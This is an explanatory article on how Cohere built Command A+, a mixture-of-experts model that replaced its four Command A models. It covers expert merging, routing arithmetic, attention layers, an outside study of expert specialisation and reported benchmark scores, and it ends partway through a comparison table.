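# Command A+: how Cohere merged its Command A models into one

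## The Command A models before May 2026

Command A+ is a large language model that the Canadian company Cohere released on 20 May 2026. It accepts text and images, can write out its reasoning before it answers, works in 48 languages and can operate other software. Cohere had previously spread these abilities over four models. Command A handled general work and questions about a company's documents, Command A Vision images, Command A Reasoning multi-step problems, and Command A Translate translation.

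### Cohere and its customers

Cohere started in Toronto in 2019 and builds models mainly for businesses and governments rather than consumers (AFP, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026). Cohere (2026) describes its product as "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments", meaning AI that customers can run and control without depending on a foreign provider. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). Six weeks later the Canadian government announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, called a big step toward digital sovereignty.

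Many of these customers cannot send their data to someone else's servers. Firms in finance and healthcare often have to keep their AI models inside their own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere releases a low-cost AI model that requires only two GPUs* (2025), so they must own or rent the hardware. The costly part is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs language models. Cohere's main selling point in *Introducing Command A* (2025) was that the model needed two GPUs where others could need as many as 32. The software developer Simon Willison read that emphasis as a sign of what Cohere's paying customers value most (Willison, *Introducing Command A*, 2025).

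The number of models matters for the same reason. While a model runs, a GPU has to hold its parameters in memory. These are the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to calculate its output. Command A has 111 billion parameters. At 8 bits each they fill 111 gigabytes, which is too much for one Nvidia H100 (80 gigabytes) but fits on two. At 4 bits each they fill about 56 gigabytes and fit on one, at some risk to quality. A second model of the same size needs the same amount of memory again, even when nobody is using it. Someone also has to install, test and secure each model, and write the software that sends each request to the right one.

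A company that wanted both Command A Reasoning and Command A Vision on reserved hardware in Oracle's cloud had to rent two clusters. Oracle added them as separate models on 21 January 2026 (*New Cohere Command A Reasoning and Vision in OCI Generative AI*, 2026), and its rules require all the access points on a cluster to lead to the same model (*Cohere Command A Vision*). Paying per call for shared hardware avoids this, but it does not help a bank that needs the model on its own machines.

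### The four models

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. Oracle advises its customers to count about four characters per token. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. At four characters per token, a window of 256,000 tokens (256K) holds about a million characters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, though the licence may restrict how they are used.

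Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Cohere gives this sample question for its own reasoning model: if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. A model that first lists the family members is more likely to count her.

All four of the earlier models are dense, which means that they use every parameter for every token.

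| Model | Released | Parameters | Input | Languages | Context window | Longest output | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 13 March 2025 | 111 billion | Text | 23 | 256K | 8K | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A Vision | 31 July 2025 | 112 billion | Text and images | 6 | 128K | 8K | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A Reasoning | 21 August 2025 | 111 billion | Text | 23 | 256K | 32K | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A Translate | 28 August 2025 | 111 billion | Text | 23 | 16K (8K in, 8K out) | 8K | CC-BY-NC |

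The sizes are so close because Cohere made the three later models out of Command A. Cohere made Command A by merging six expert models, as its technical report, *Command A* (2025), describes. For Vision, Cohere joined a language model based on Command A to a component that turns images into tokens, which is why it has slightly more parameters. Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues, in *Command-A-Translate*, describe the translation model as built from Command A.

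Cohere trained Command A, the general-purpose model of the group, for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages in a company's files and the model answers from them, with citations. Customers used it to find the human-resources policy for a particular office, review regulations and analyse long financial reports. Cohere's *Command A* lists the model's 23 languages. Thirteen are European, including English, Portuguese, Greek and Ukrainian, and the other ten are Arabic, Hebrew, Persian, Turkish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Command A Reasoning and Command A Translate cover the same 23.

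Command A Vision has a context window of 128K tokens, according to Cohere's documentation. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, lists a default of 32K for the copy on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but says users can raise it to 128K. A large image takes up to 3,328 tokens, so nine can nearly fill a 32K window, while Cohere's own service accepts up to 20 images in a request. The downloadable copy of Command A also has a lower default, 128K instead of the full 256K, according to Cohere Labs.

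Command A Translate has by far the smallest context window. It accepts 8K tokens of input, around ten pages of English, so customers have to split long contracts into pieces. Cohere intended the model for such documents. It argued in *Command A Translate* (2025) that contracts, financial reports and customer records should not pass through consumer translation services, and offered a model that firms could run behind their own firewall.

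The licence in the last column, Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial, lets people download and study the weights but not use them in a business. To use the models commercially, the companies Cohere designed them for had to buy a licence or pay for its hosted service, as Willison (2025) noted when Vision came out.

Running all four Command A models would have taken between five and ten GPUs by Cohere's own figures, depending on how far the customer compressed them and which advice on Command A Reasoning the customer followed. Command A needs two GPUs. Command A Vision needs two A100s, an older Nvidia chip, or one H100 at 4 bits, according to Cohere's *Introducing Command A Vision* (2025). Command A Translate needs one or two GPUs. Cohere has given conflicting advice for Command A Reasoning. At launch it said that one H100 or A100 was enough for a 128K context window and that 256K needed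 two or more, but it now specifies four H100s for production work.

Few customers would have wanted all four models, and there was a case for keeping them separate. Slator's *Cohere Targets Enterprise AI Translation with Command A Translate* placed the translation model within a broader shift toward single-purpose models that can outperform much larger general ones. A localization company that only translates gains nothing from a model that can also read charts. But separate models were a problem for tasks that needed the abilities of more than one.

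### An invoice that no single model could process

Suppose a company wants an agent (a model that works through several steps and uses other software) to process a scanned invoice in Arabic. The agent has to read the page, work out whether the amounts and terms make sense, and look up the matching order in the company's database.

Command A, Command A Reasoning and Command A Translate cannot read a scanned Arabic invoice because they accept only text, and a scan is an image. Command A Vision accepts images, and Cohere built it with scanned documents, invoices and forms in mind, but it officially supports only English, Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Spanish (Cohere, 2025). It might still read some of the Arabic, since Cohere had trained its parent model on the language, but a company that uses the output to pay suppliers would want more reliable results.

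Even if Vision read the page correctly, it would have to skip the reasoning step. Cohere calls Command A+ its first multimodal reasoning model, meaning the first that takes images as well as text, so Vision had no reasoning mode. Vision could not perform the last step either, because Cohere states that the model does not support tool use.

A language model needs tools to do anything outside its own text. Cohere Labs illustrates tool use for Command A Reasoning with a sales database. The developer first gives the model the tool's name, a description of what it does, and the one input it needs, a date. A user then asks for a summary of sales on 29 September 2023. The model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and the date. The developer's program runs the query and adds the result to the conversation, in this case total sales of 10,000 and 250 units sold. The model then writes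 its answer from those figures and can mark which result supports which number. In the invoice task, the order number would replace the date.

Command A Reasoning could therefore do the second and third steps in Arabic, once another model or program had done the first. Command A could also make the database call, but without writing out its reasoning. Command A Translate could translate the Arabic text into English after another program had extracted it. This would help a human reader but not the agent, since Command A Reasoning already works in Arabic.

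The practical solution was to chain two systems. The first, either Vision used outside its supported languages or a separate text-recognition program, converts the scan to text, which Command A Reasoning then processes. If the first system misreads a digit, Command A Reasoning cannot check the text against the scan, and it will search the database for the wrong order or approve the wrong amount. The company also has to host two models and maintain the connection between them. A French invoice avoids the language problem but still requires both models, because Vision cannot query the database and Command A Reasoning cannot process images.

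### The token budget

Cohere had already removed one of the divisions, between quick models and reasoning models. Developers at the time often kept both, using the quick model for simple requests and the reasoning model for hard ones, because every token of reasoning takes time and computing power. Command A Reasoning can do both jobs. Cohere's *Reasoning Capabilities* describes it as a hybrid whose reasoning, which Cohere calls thinking, is on by default. A developer can switch thinking off with one setting, and the model then answers directly.

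Between those two settings, the developer can set a token budget, which limits how much the model may write before it answers. With a budget of 500 tokens, the model starts its final response after at most 500 tokens of thinking, even if it hasn't finished working the problem out. The thinking and the answer share the 32K output limit, so Cohere advises leaving at least 1,000 tokens for the answer, which limits the budget to 31,000. In general, Cohere recommends setting no budget.

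Cohere's *Command A Reasoning* (2025) claimed that this control "eliminates the need" for separate reasoning and non-reasoning models. In a supporting test on difficult questions that require several linked searches, Command A Reasoning did better than Command A even with thinking switched off, and better still as the budget grew. This is some evidence that a model can learn to reason without getting worse at quick answers. But Cohere ran the test itself, in its own workplace product, for which it had specifically trained Command A Reasoning, so the result may not carry over to all of Command A's uses. Cohere also kept Command A available. When it retired several other models in April 2026, its *Release Notes* recommended both Command A and Command A Reasoning among the replacements.

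### North and the release of Command A+

North is Cohere's workplace product. Employees ask questions about their organization's records in a chat window, and North can find a file from a general description of its contents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere launches its North AI productivity platform into general availability* (2025). Employees can also create agents by describing a task in plain text, such as generating a report or summarizing documents, according to BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North*. Cohere gave selected clients early access in January 2025 and opened North to all customers on 6 August. Dell and the Royal Bank of Canada were among the first customers.

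North connects to Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Outlook and SharePoint, and it can run on as few as two GPUs, even on a network with no outside connection, according to Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available*. This made it awkward to have separate models for reasoning and vision. A company's SharePoint files include scans, slides and photographs, but North's core model from August 2025 was Command A Reasoning, which reads only text. Adding Command A Vision meant fitting a second model of more than 100 billion parameters into an installation that Cohere had promoted for its small size.

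When Cohere released Command A Translate in August 2025, its researcher Tom Kocmi told Slator that the next challenge was to keep the model's translation quality in the "upcoming core general model".

Nine months later Cohere released Command A+. In *Introducing Command A+* (2026), the company traced the model to a year of deploying North with customers and said it had set out to build a unified model that would simplify deployment, run locally and combine abilities from across the Command family. It called Command A+ "the last model in the Command A family". The model takes text and images, reasons, calls tools and covers 48 languages, including Arabic, so in principle it can take the Arabic invoice from scan to database by itself. Its answers can run to 64K tokens, longer than any of its predecessors could write. Cohere gives its context window as 128K tokens, half that of Command A and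 Command A Reasoning.

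## How one model was built to do all of it

Cohere had combined separately trained skills before, when it merged six expert models into Command A in 2025. Unlike Command A, Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks.

The word "expert" means different things in the two designs. The six expert models behind Command A were complete language models, each trained for one skill. A routed expert in Command A+ is a small network inside one layer. Cohere has not said that it assigned a skill to any routed expert, and outside researchers who looked for groups of specialists found only one clear case.

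### Averaging six models into Command A

According to its technical report on Command A, Cohere began with a pre-trained model, which had learned general patterns of language by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Cohere taught this model to follow instructions and then made six copies. It trained each copy further in one area: code, safety, retrieval-augmented generation, mathematics, multilingual work, or general tasks with long inputs. In this supervised training, the models learned to reproduce example answers. Cohere then averaged the six expert models into one.

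Cohere then repeated the cycle with different training methods. It trained six copies of the averaged model with reinforcement learning or related methods, which push a model toward answers that score well. The scoring depended on the subject. For code, the score was the fraction of tests a program passed, so passing a fifth of them scored 0.2, while an answer without code scored −1. For safety and multilingual work, Cohere used pairs of answers with one marked as better. It then averaged the six new expert models and finished with a round of general training that it calls polishing.

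The averaging itself is simple. Every parameter in the merged model is a weighted average of the six parameters in the same position:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆, where w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆ = 1

Here θ₁ to θ₆ are the full sets of parameters of the six expert models, and w₁ to w₆ are the weights Cohere gave them. Suppose one parameter is 0.20 in the code model and 0.10 in the other five. If the code model has a weight of 0.25 and the others share the remaining 0.75, the merged value is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125. The merged model is no larger than any one of the six. Keeping all six and sending each question to the right one would have taken six times the memory.

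Cohere chose merging over the usual method of training one model on all the data at once, partly because the subjects differ so much. A computer can generate code and mathematics problems in bulk and check the answers, while safety and retrieval depend more on human-labelled examples. With separate expert models, each team could choose its own data and training settings, and Cohere could rebalance the skills afterwards by changing six numbers instead of retraining.

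Balancing the expert models was hard. Their weights add up to one, so giving more to one model leaves less for the others. Raising the code model's weight usually improved the merged model's code, but Cohere found it much harder to predict which other skills would suffer. It searched by hand, raising the weight of whichever subject was lagging and then trying small changes around the best candidate. The more complicated methods it tried for combining the models brought no significant improvement. Averaging takes little computing power, but Cohere tracked about 500 measures of performance, so testing each candidate became the bottleneck.

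Some expert models also interfered with one another. Cohere detected these "collisions" by leaving out one model at a time and checking whether the rest improved. Even small differences in the style or formatting of the training data could cause them. Cohere addressed this by mixing a little data from the other subjects into each expert model's training. Even the strongest mathematics models sometimes made the merged model worse, and Cohere concluded that consistency among the expert models mattered more than any one model's peak performance.

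Training every expert model from the same starting model also helped. Some subjects need special tokens, such as the markers for a tool call, and an expert model that isn't trained on these tokens has no useful parameters for them. Training the shared starting model on all the special tokens worked better than taking those parameters only from the expert models that used them. The starting model could also already handle long inputs, an ability that later training tends to damage and that Cohere found difficult to restore.

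On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the best expert model for each measure, and most scores were within 2.5%. The merge preserved retrieval and general skills best and code worst. Brief further training at a low learning rate, which changes the parameters only slightly, raised many scores to the expert level or above. These figures compare the merged model with the expert models, so they do not show whether ordinary training on all the data would have done better.

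Polishing made a larger difference in human evaluations. Cohere's annotators compared Command A's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a 50% win rate meaning a tie. Before polishing, the merged model's win rate was 43.2% on general questions, 41.4% on reasoning and 30.0% on code. The finished model reached 50.4%, 51.4% and 46.8%.

The code expert was clearly better than the finished Command A at some tasks, so a company that needed a model only for code might have lost some performance. The code expert scored 64.6% at translating COBOL, an old language still common in business software, into Python, while Command A scored 55.7%. On the development set of Spider, a test of writing database queries, the code expert scored 85.5% and Command A scored 79.5%. But Command A did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (26.8% against 23.4%), where its broader training seems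 to have helped. Polishing also affected these scores, so merging alone does not explain the differences.

Cohere could not have made Command A+ by averaging the four Command A models in this way. Averaging only works on models of identical shape, where every parameter has a counterpart in the others, but Command A+ has almost twice as many parameters as Command A, in a different arrangement.

### One token through a Command A+ layer

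A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which the model's layers revise one after another. Command A+ has 32 layers, according to *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026). Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

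Command A is a dense model, with one large feed-forward network in each layer. Command A+ has 128 smaller ones, called routed experts, and each token goes through eight of them. Cohere Labs also describes one shared expert that processes every token. It can learn what nearly all text requires, which leaves the routed experts freer to specialize.

A small component called the router chooses the eight. It multiplies the token's vector, h, by a set of learned numbers for each expert, rᵢ, which gives expert i a raw score:

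zᵢ = rᵢ · h

A sigmoid function turns each raw score into a number between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ))

The router keeps the eight experts with the highest scores. It divides each of their scores by the total of the eight, so that the resulting weights add up to one:

gᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of the eight chosen p values)

Each chosen expert then processes the vector. The layer multiplies the experts' outputs by their weights, adds them together, and adds the output of the shared expert:

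y = E_shared(h) + (sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(h) over the eight chosen experts)

The code for Command A+ in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, follows these steps. It also has an option to halve the final sum, which gives the average of the shared and routed parts. Cohere Labs does not say in its description whether the model uses the sum or the average.

A smaller layer, with four routed experts of which the router picks two, shows the arithmetic:

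| Routed expert | Raw score (z) | After the sigmoid (p) | Chosen | Weight (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.88 | Yes | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 | No | none |
| C | −1.0 | 0.27 | No | none |
| D | 1.0 | 0.73 | Yes | 0.45 |

The weight of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.73), or 0.55, and the weight of D is 0.45. Each expert outputs a long vector. Suppose that at one position in these vectors, A produces 10, D produces 20 and the shared expert produces 3. The layer's output at that position is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 20 + 3 = 17.5. The layer doesn't run experts B and C for this token.

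Many MoE models use the softmax function instead of the sigmoid. Softmax would have given A and D weights of 0.73 and 0.27, because it exaggerates the gap between raw scores. The sigmoid scores each expert separately and produces a more even mix here.

Each layer has its own router and its own 128 experts, and the router chooses eight of them afresh for every token. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to make that choice, so two tokens in the same sentence can take quite different paths through the model. A customer's request therefore never goes as a whole to "the translation expert" or "the code expert".

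The published sizes imply that each expert has roughly 50 million parameters per layer. Command A+ stores 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion for any one token. The other 193 billion belong to the 120 routed experts, out of 128, that the token skips in each layer. Dividing 193 billion by 120 gives about 1.6 billion parameters per expert across all 32 layers, or about 50 million in a single layer. Command A is more than 2,000 times as large as one of these single-layer experts. The parts of Command A+ that process every token, including attention and the shared expert, have only about 12 billion parameters in total.

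An MoE model saves computation but does not save memory in the same way. The model may use any of the 128 experts for the next token, so a customer normally keeps all of them loaded.

### Keeping the experts busy

Without correction, a router can come to overuse a few experts. If some experts happen to do well early in training, the router sends them more tokens, so they improve faster and receive even more. The other experts then take up memory without contributing much. Uneven traffic also slows training, because developers usually spread the experts over many GPUs, and the less busy GPUs have to wait for the busiest one.

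Cohere Labs says it balances the load across experts with an additive bias. In the usual form of this method, the training program adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses. It raises the number for experts that have received too few tokens and lowers it for those that have received too many. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. Their weights still come from the original scores, so an expert does not gain influence over the answer just because it was underused.

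In the example above, suppose expert B has been receiving too few tokens and is given a bias of 0.15. Its selection score rises from 0.62 to 0.77, above D's 0.73, so the router picks A and B. Their weights are calculated from the original scores, without the bias, so A gets 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.62), or 0.59, and B gets 0.41.

An older approach adds a penalty for uneven traffic to the training objective, which sacrifices some accuracy in predicting text for better balance. The bias largely avoids this tradeoff. Cohere has not published the size of its bias or the rule for updating it. The routing function in vLLM has "bias" in its name but does not add one, so the bias may be used only during training.

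Cohere Labs also describes the training as "fully dropless". Some MoE training programs limit how many tokens an expert can take in each batch. Suppose a batch has 16,000 tokens and the router sends each one to eight experts. That makes 128,000 assignments, or an average of 1,000 for each of the 128 experts. If the limit is 1,000 and the router assigns 1,500 tokens to the same expert, that expert doesn't process 500 of them, and the model learns nothing from those pairings. In dropless training, the expert processes all 1,500. Balancing still matters because a batch takes longer when the tokens are spread unevenly across experts.

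### Local and global attention

Attention lets the model connect a clause in a contract with a definition many pages earlier, which routed experts cannot do because they work on one token at a time. Command A+ keeps the attention pattern of Command A. Three out of every four attention layers use a sliding window, which lets a token draw only on nearby tokens. The fourth is global and lets a token draw on everything before it. The model has 32 layers, of which 24 are sliding-window and eight are global.

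Cohere Labs does not give the size of the window. Hugging Face's *Cohere2 MoE*, the documentation for its version of the model's code, lists a default of 4,096 tokens, or about five pages of English. Command A+ may use a different size, since other defaults on the page do not match the model.

Sliding-window layers use rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two tokens are and help with word order and grammar. Global layers add no position information, so they match tokens mainly by content, however far apart the tokens are.

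The main benefit is lower memory use on long documents. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. A sliding-window layer can discard the results for tokens outside its window. If the window is 4,096 tokens, a 128,000-token input needs only about 27% of the storage that 32 global layers would take. Cohere measured a similar effect in Command A. At 128,000 tokens, it needed 32.9% as much of this memory as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model with only global attention. At 8,000 tokens, it needed 75% as much.

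Cohere's tests suggest that Command A is still good at finding distant information, even though having fewer global layers could have made it worse. On RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining facts in long inputs, Command A scored 97.2 at 4,000 tokens and 90.0 at 128,000. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.5 to 66.6 over the same range. Command A+ would need its own test, since the rest of each layer has changed.

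### What Cohere has disclosed about training

Cohere has revealed much less about how it trained Command A+ than about how it trained Command A. Command A came with a long technical report that covered training schedules, merging experiments and detailed test results. As of early December 2026, Cohere does not appear to have published a similar report for Command A+. The available facts come from Cohere's documentation, the model card, the launch announcements and a training data summary it published under the EU's AI Act.

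Cohere trained the model in the usual stages, pre-training it on a large collection of unlabelled data and then using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve it across many kinds of task.

Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) describes the data in more detail. The training text includes pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, along with code, technical documentation and material from education, government and science. For images, Cohere concentrated on the tables, charts, PDFs and infographics that offices use. It obtained some datasets from outside companies and hired specialists to create or improve examples of business tasks. Cohere also used its own web crawler until some point before August 2025, and it may have used de-identified customer data from its hosted service where its terms and the customer's settings allowed this.

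Cohere gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 April 2025 but says it collected training data until April 2026. Both dates can be correct if the later data was mostly exercises and example answers, which teach a model how to do a task but contain little about recent events. Cohere does not say whether this was the case.

Cohere also does not say that it used any weights from the older models in Command A+. The phrases "unified model" in its launch announcement and "all within the same model" in its release note are claims about what the model can do. Cohere entered "n/a" under "model dependencies" in both its documentation and the EU summary, which suggests that it did not start from an earlier model's parameters. Command A+ also has a new tokenizer, with a different list of tokens from its predecessors'.

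Cohere used Command A and other internal models to generate synthetic training data for Command A+. Some of Command A's skills may have passed to its successor through this data. Cohere has not revealed how much of the training data was made this way or which skills the synthetic data covered.

Cohere may also have reused its 2025 method in a different form, by training several copies of Command A+ for separate skills and then averaging them. This would have been possible because the copies would have had the same shape. Cohere's published account is consistent with this, but equally consistent with ordinary training.

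Cohere names the Nvidia software it used to train Command A+, but not the number of chips or the total computing power. It gives no exact count of training tokens, and the EU's form only requires companies to give broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. Cohere also hasn't published experiments that change one ingredient at a time, such as a comparison of an MoE model and a dense model trained on the same data. So when Command A+ scores higher than an older model, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the architecture, newer data, or more training.

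### Do the experts hold separate skills?

In June 2026, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, of the software developer Transformer Lab, tested whether different experts in Command A+ handle different skills, such as translation, coding and mathematics. If a group of experts holds one skill, disabling the group should damage that skill and leave the others mostly intact.

The researchers first ran labelled texts through the model and recorded how often the router used each expert. For each of six subjects (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they chose the 16 experts whose use rose most above its usual level. They fixed these six sets, and their predictions about them, before disabling anything, so they could not try many combinations and report only those that worked.

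Salomone and colleagues disabled a set of experts by lowering its router scores to minus infinity, so the router always chose the next best experts instead. They describe the router as using softmax, while Cohere Labs and the vLLM code specify a sigmoid. The method works with either function because both turn minus infinity into zero.

The researchers mainly measured how well the model predicted real text. For languages, they used Wikipedia articles, which they had not used to choose the experts. They recorded the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and expressed any loss in nats, a logarithmic unit. A loss of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls, on average, to about 37% of what it was.

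A set counted as a specialist module only if disabling it hurt its own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and hurt any related subject at most a third as much as its own. The basic version of this rule used the measured averages, and the strict version also required the result to hold across the margin of error.

| Disabled set | Loss on its own subject (nats) | Upper limit for random sets | Largest loss on a related subject | Basic rule | Strict rule |
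|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | none given | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic set passed the strict rule. Without that set, the model gave the correct next token in Arabic about a sixth of the probability it had given before, while its English declined much less. Three sets passed the basic rule, but the count could easily have been two or four, because the Spanish set passed by 0.002 nats and the code set failed by 0.009.

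Every set except the one for general reasoning mattered to its own subject, but most of them also mattered to other subjects. For example, disabling the Spanish set damaged the model's Arabic, even though the two sets shared only two of their 16 experts.

The mathematics result depended on how it was measured. In the table, disabling the mathematics set barely harmed general reasoning. But when the researchers had the model solve problems without it, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that mathematics and general reasoning share experts. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers used only 80 questions from MMLU-Pro and 25 from MATH-500, where the drop amounts to four questions.

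Code produced the opposite pattern. Disabling the code experts did not change the model's score on 60 HumanEval programming tasks. But the model became much worse at predicting the text of programming problems, by 1.29 nats, and worse on mathematics problems, by 0.62 nats. The code experts help to process code, but other experts may be able to replace them when the model writes a program. The test could also have missed a small drop in programming ability, since it used only 60 tasks and one run.

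The researchers tested whether their method could detect specialization at all by applying it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Like Command A+, it has 128 routed experts per layer and uses eight at a time, and earlier research had found that it has separate groups of experts for languages and tasks. The researchers scored the overlap between sets of experts from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). In Qwen3, the sets for different languages had an overlap of 0.60, while language and task sets had an overlap of only 0.19. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so language and task experts were much less separate.

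This control supports the first stage of the method, mapping which experts the router sends tokens to. The reported Qwen3 figures do not show what happens when those experts are disabled. The two comparisons also used different texts and somewhat different groupings, and the researchers did not test a model known to have no specialists.

Compression might also have explained the result, since the researchers had used the 4-bit version of Command A+ and rounding the parameters could have blurred differences between experts. They repeated the test on the 16-bit version and got nearly the same result. The Arabic set was again the only one to pass the strict rule, with a loss of 1.81 nats against a limit of 0.69 for random sets. The Spanish set now narrowly failed the basic rule.

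It is not clear why Arabic stands out. Salomone and colleagues point to its distinct script and vocabulary, which a router can recognize easily. But Chinese has a distinct script too, and its set failed both rules. The researchers acknowledge that one positive case is too few to explain which languages get their own experts.

The way they chose the sets may also have hidden some specialists. As they describe it, they picked 16 expert numbers and disabled the same numbers in every layer. Nothing in the architecture connects expert 30 in one layer with expert 30 in the next, so a group chosen separately for each layer might have been more specialized. The researchers also estimated the limits for random sets from only about ten draws, and they did not test retrieval, tool use or safety.

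Even so, the results suggest that most skills in Command A+ are spread over many experts, and that a single expert often contributes to several skills. In another test, the researchers disabled up to 32 of the experts used most across all subjects. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually and by only about 11 points, as it would if other experts could take over much of the work.

Command A+ therefore probably does not contain a smaller Command A Translate or a code model that Cohere's customers could use on its own. Arabic may be a partial exception, but the 16 experts in that set still depend on the shared expert, the attention layers and whichever other experts the router selects.

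## Reasoning and tool use: compared with Command A Reasoning

When Cohere released Command A Reasoning in August 2025, it promoted the model mainly for agentic tasks, in which a model takes several steps and calls tools. Cohere (2025) told developers that it was the best Command model at using tools. In its launch post, Cohere also claimed that it outperformed three rivals that companies could run on their own hardware: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 0528 and Mistral's Magistral Medium.

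Cohere had compared Command A Reasoning with gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 on three tests. BFCL-v3 covers a wide range of tool calls, both single and chained. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. The third test was Cohere's own translation of τ-bench into Arabic, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Command A Reasoning came first on all three. On τ-bench, Cohere averaged ten runs of its own model but used the officially reported scores for the other two, so the conditions may not have been the same.

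Nine months later, Cohere compared Command A+ with Command A Reasoning. The largest gain it reported was on a newer version of τ-bench, in which the customer has a faulty phone.

### A phone with no signal

In the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, the agent has all the tools and the customer only talks. In technical support, however, the fault may be in the customer's phone, where the agent cannot reach it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a set of telecom tasks in which the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

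A second language model plays the customer. The agent has 13 tools for working with the phone company's records, such as looking up an account or enabling roaming. The customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, such as checking its status or switching airplane mode on and off. The agent also gets a policy document that explains how to diagnose common problems. The customer is told to use a tool only when the agent asks, to do one thing at a time, and never to make up a result.

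In one task, the test program turns on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The simulated customer, John Smith, knows only that his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. In a successful run, the agent takes his phone number, finds his account and asks whether airplane mode is on. He checks the phone and says it is. The phone's status report also lists the SIM card as invalid, but he doesn't mention this. He turns airplane mode off when the agent asks, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognize it, and tells him to take it out and put it back in. The phone now shows a full signal.

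At the end of this task, the program checks only whether the phone's service status is "connected". An agent that gave up after fixing airplane mode would fail with no partial credit, even if it had been clear and polite.

Barres and colleagues built the tasks from 15 groups of simple faults. Each fault has code to create it, fix it and check the result. The researchers combined the faults into 2,285 tasks and chose 114 of them. The hardest tasks involve picture messages, which may fail for several reasons at once. These tasks take six actions on average and as many as 12. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, almost never solved a telecom task that needed more than seven actions.

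Much of the difficulty comes from guiding the customer. When the researchers gave the agent all the tools, including those for the phone, the success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. In the normal version, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. A model could therefore do badly on this test despite doing well on the ones Cohere had used in August 2025.

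The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review 50 telecom conversations, and in three of them the customer's error prevented the agent from solving the task. The rate was about twice as high in the shop and airline tasks, where the customer has no tools and works only from written instructions.

### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench Hard tests a more technical kind of tool use. A terminal is a text window for controlling a computer by typing commands. Each task consists of an instruction, an isolated software environment, and a script that tests the result, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. In one task from the wider benchmark, the model receives a file of measurements from a sample of graphene, a form of carbon, and has to fit curves to two peaks in the data. The instruction does not list the steps, so a model would have to inspect the file,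 work out its format, write a program to fit the peaks, and correct the program if it failed.

The tasks in the Hard version cover software engineering, system administration and data processing. Cohere ran them with Terminus-2, a program that passes the model's commands to the terminal and returns the output.

### Cohere's scores and the independent ones

Cohere reported that Command A+ scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, up from 37% for Command A Reasoning. On the usual 114 tasks, that is an increase from about 42 solved to about 97. The score on Terminal-Bench Hard rose from 3% to 25%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, the score rose from 57% to 90%, according to VentureBeat.

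Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had access to Command A+ before its release. The company's *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) also puts the model's Terminal-Bench Hard score at about 25%. Opper, a gateway that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists independent scores for Command A+, including 81% on τ²-Bench Telecom.

Command A Reasoning does not appear to have independent scores on these tests. The nearest substitute is the original Command A, from which Cohere built it. Design for Online's *Cohere* lists Artificial Analysis's scores for the original model.

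| Test | Command A, independent | Command A Reasoning, from Cohere | Command A+, from Cohere | Command A+, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
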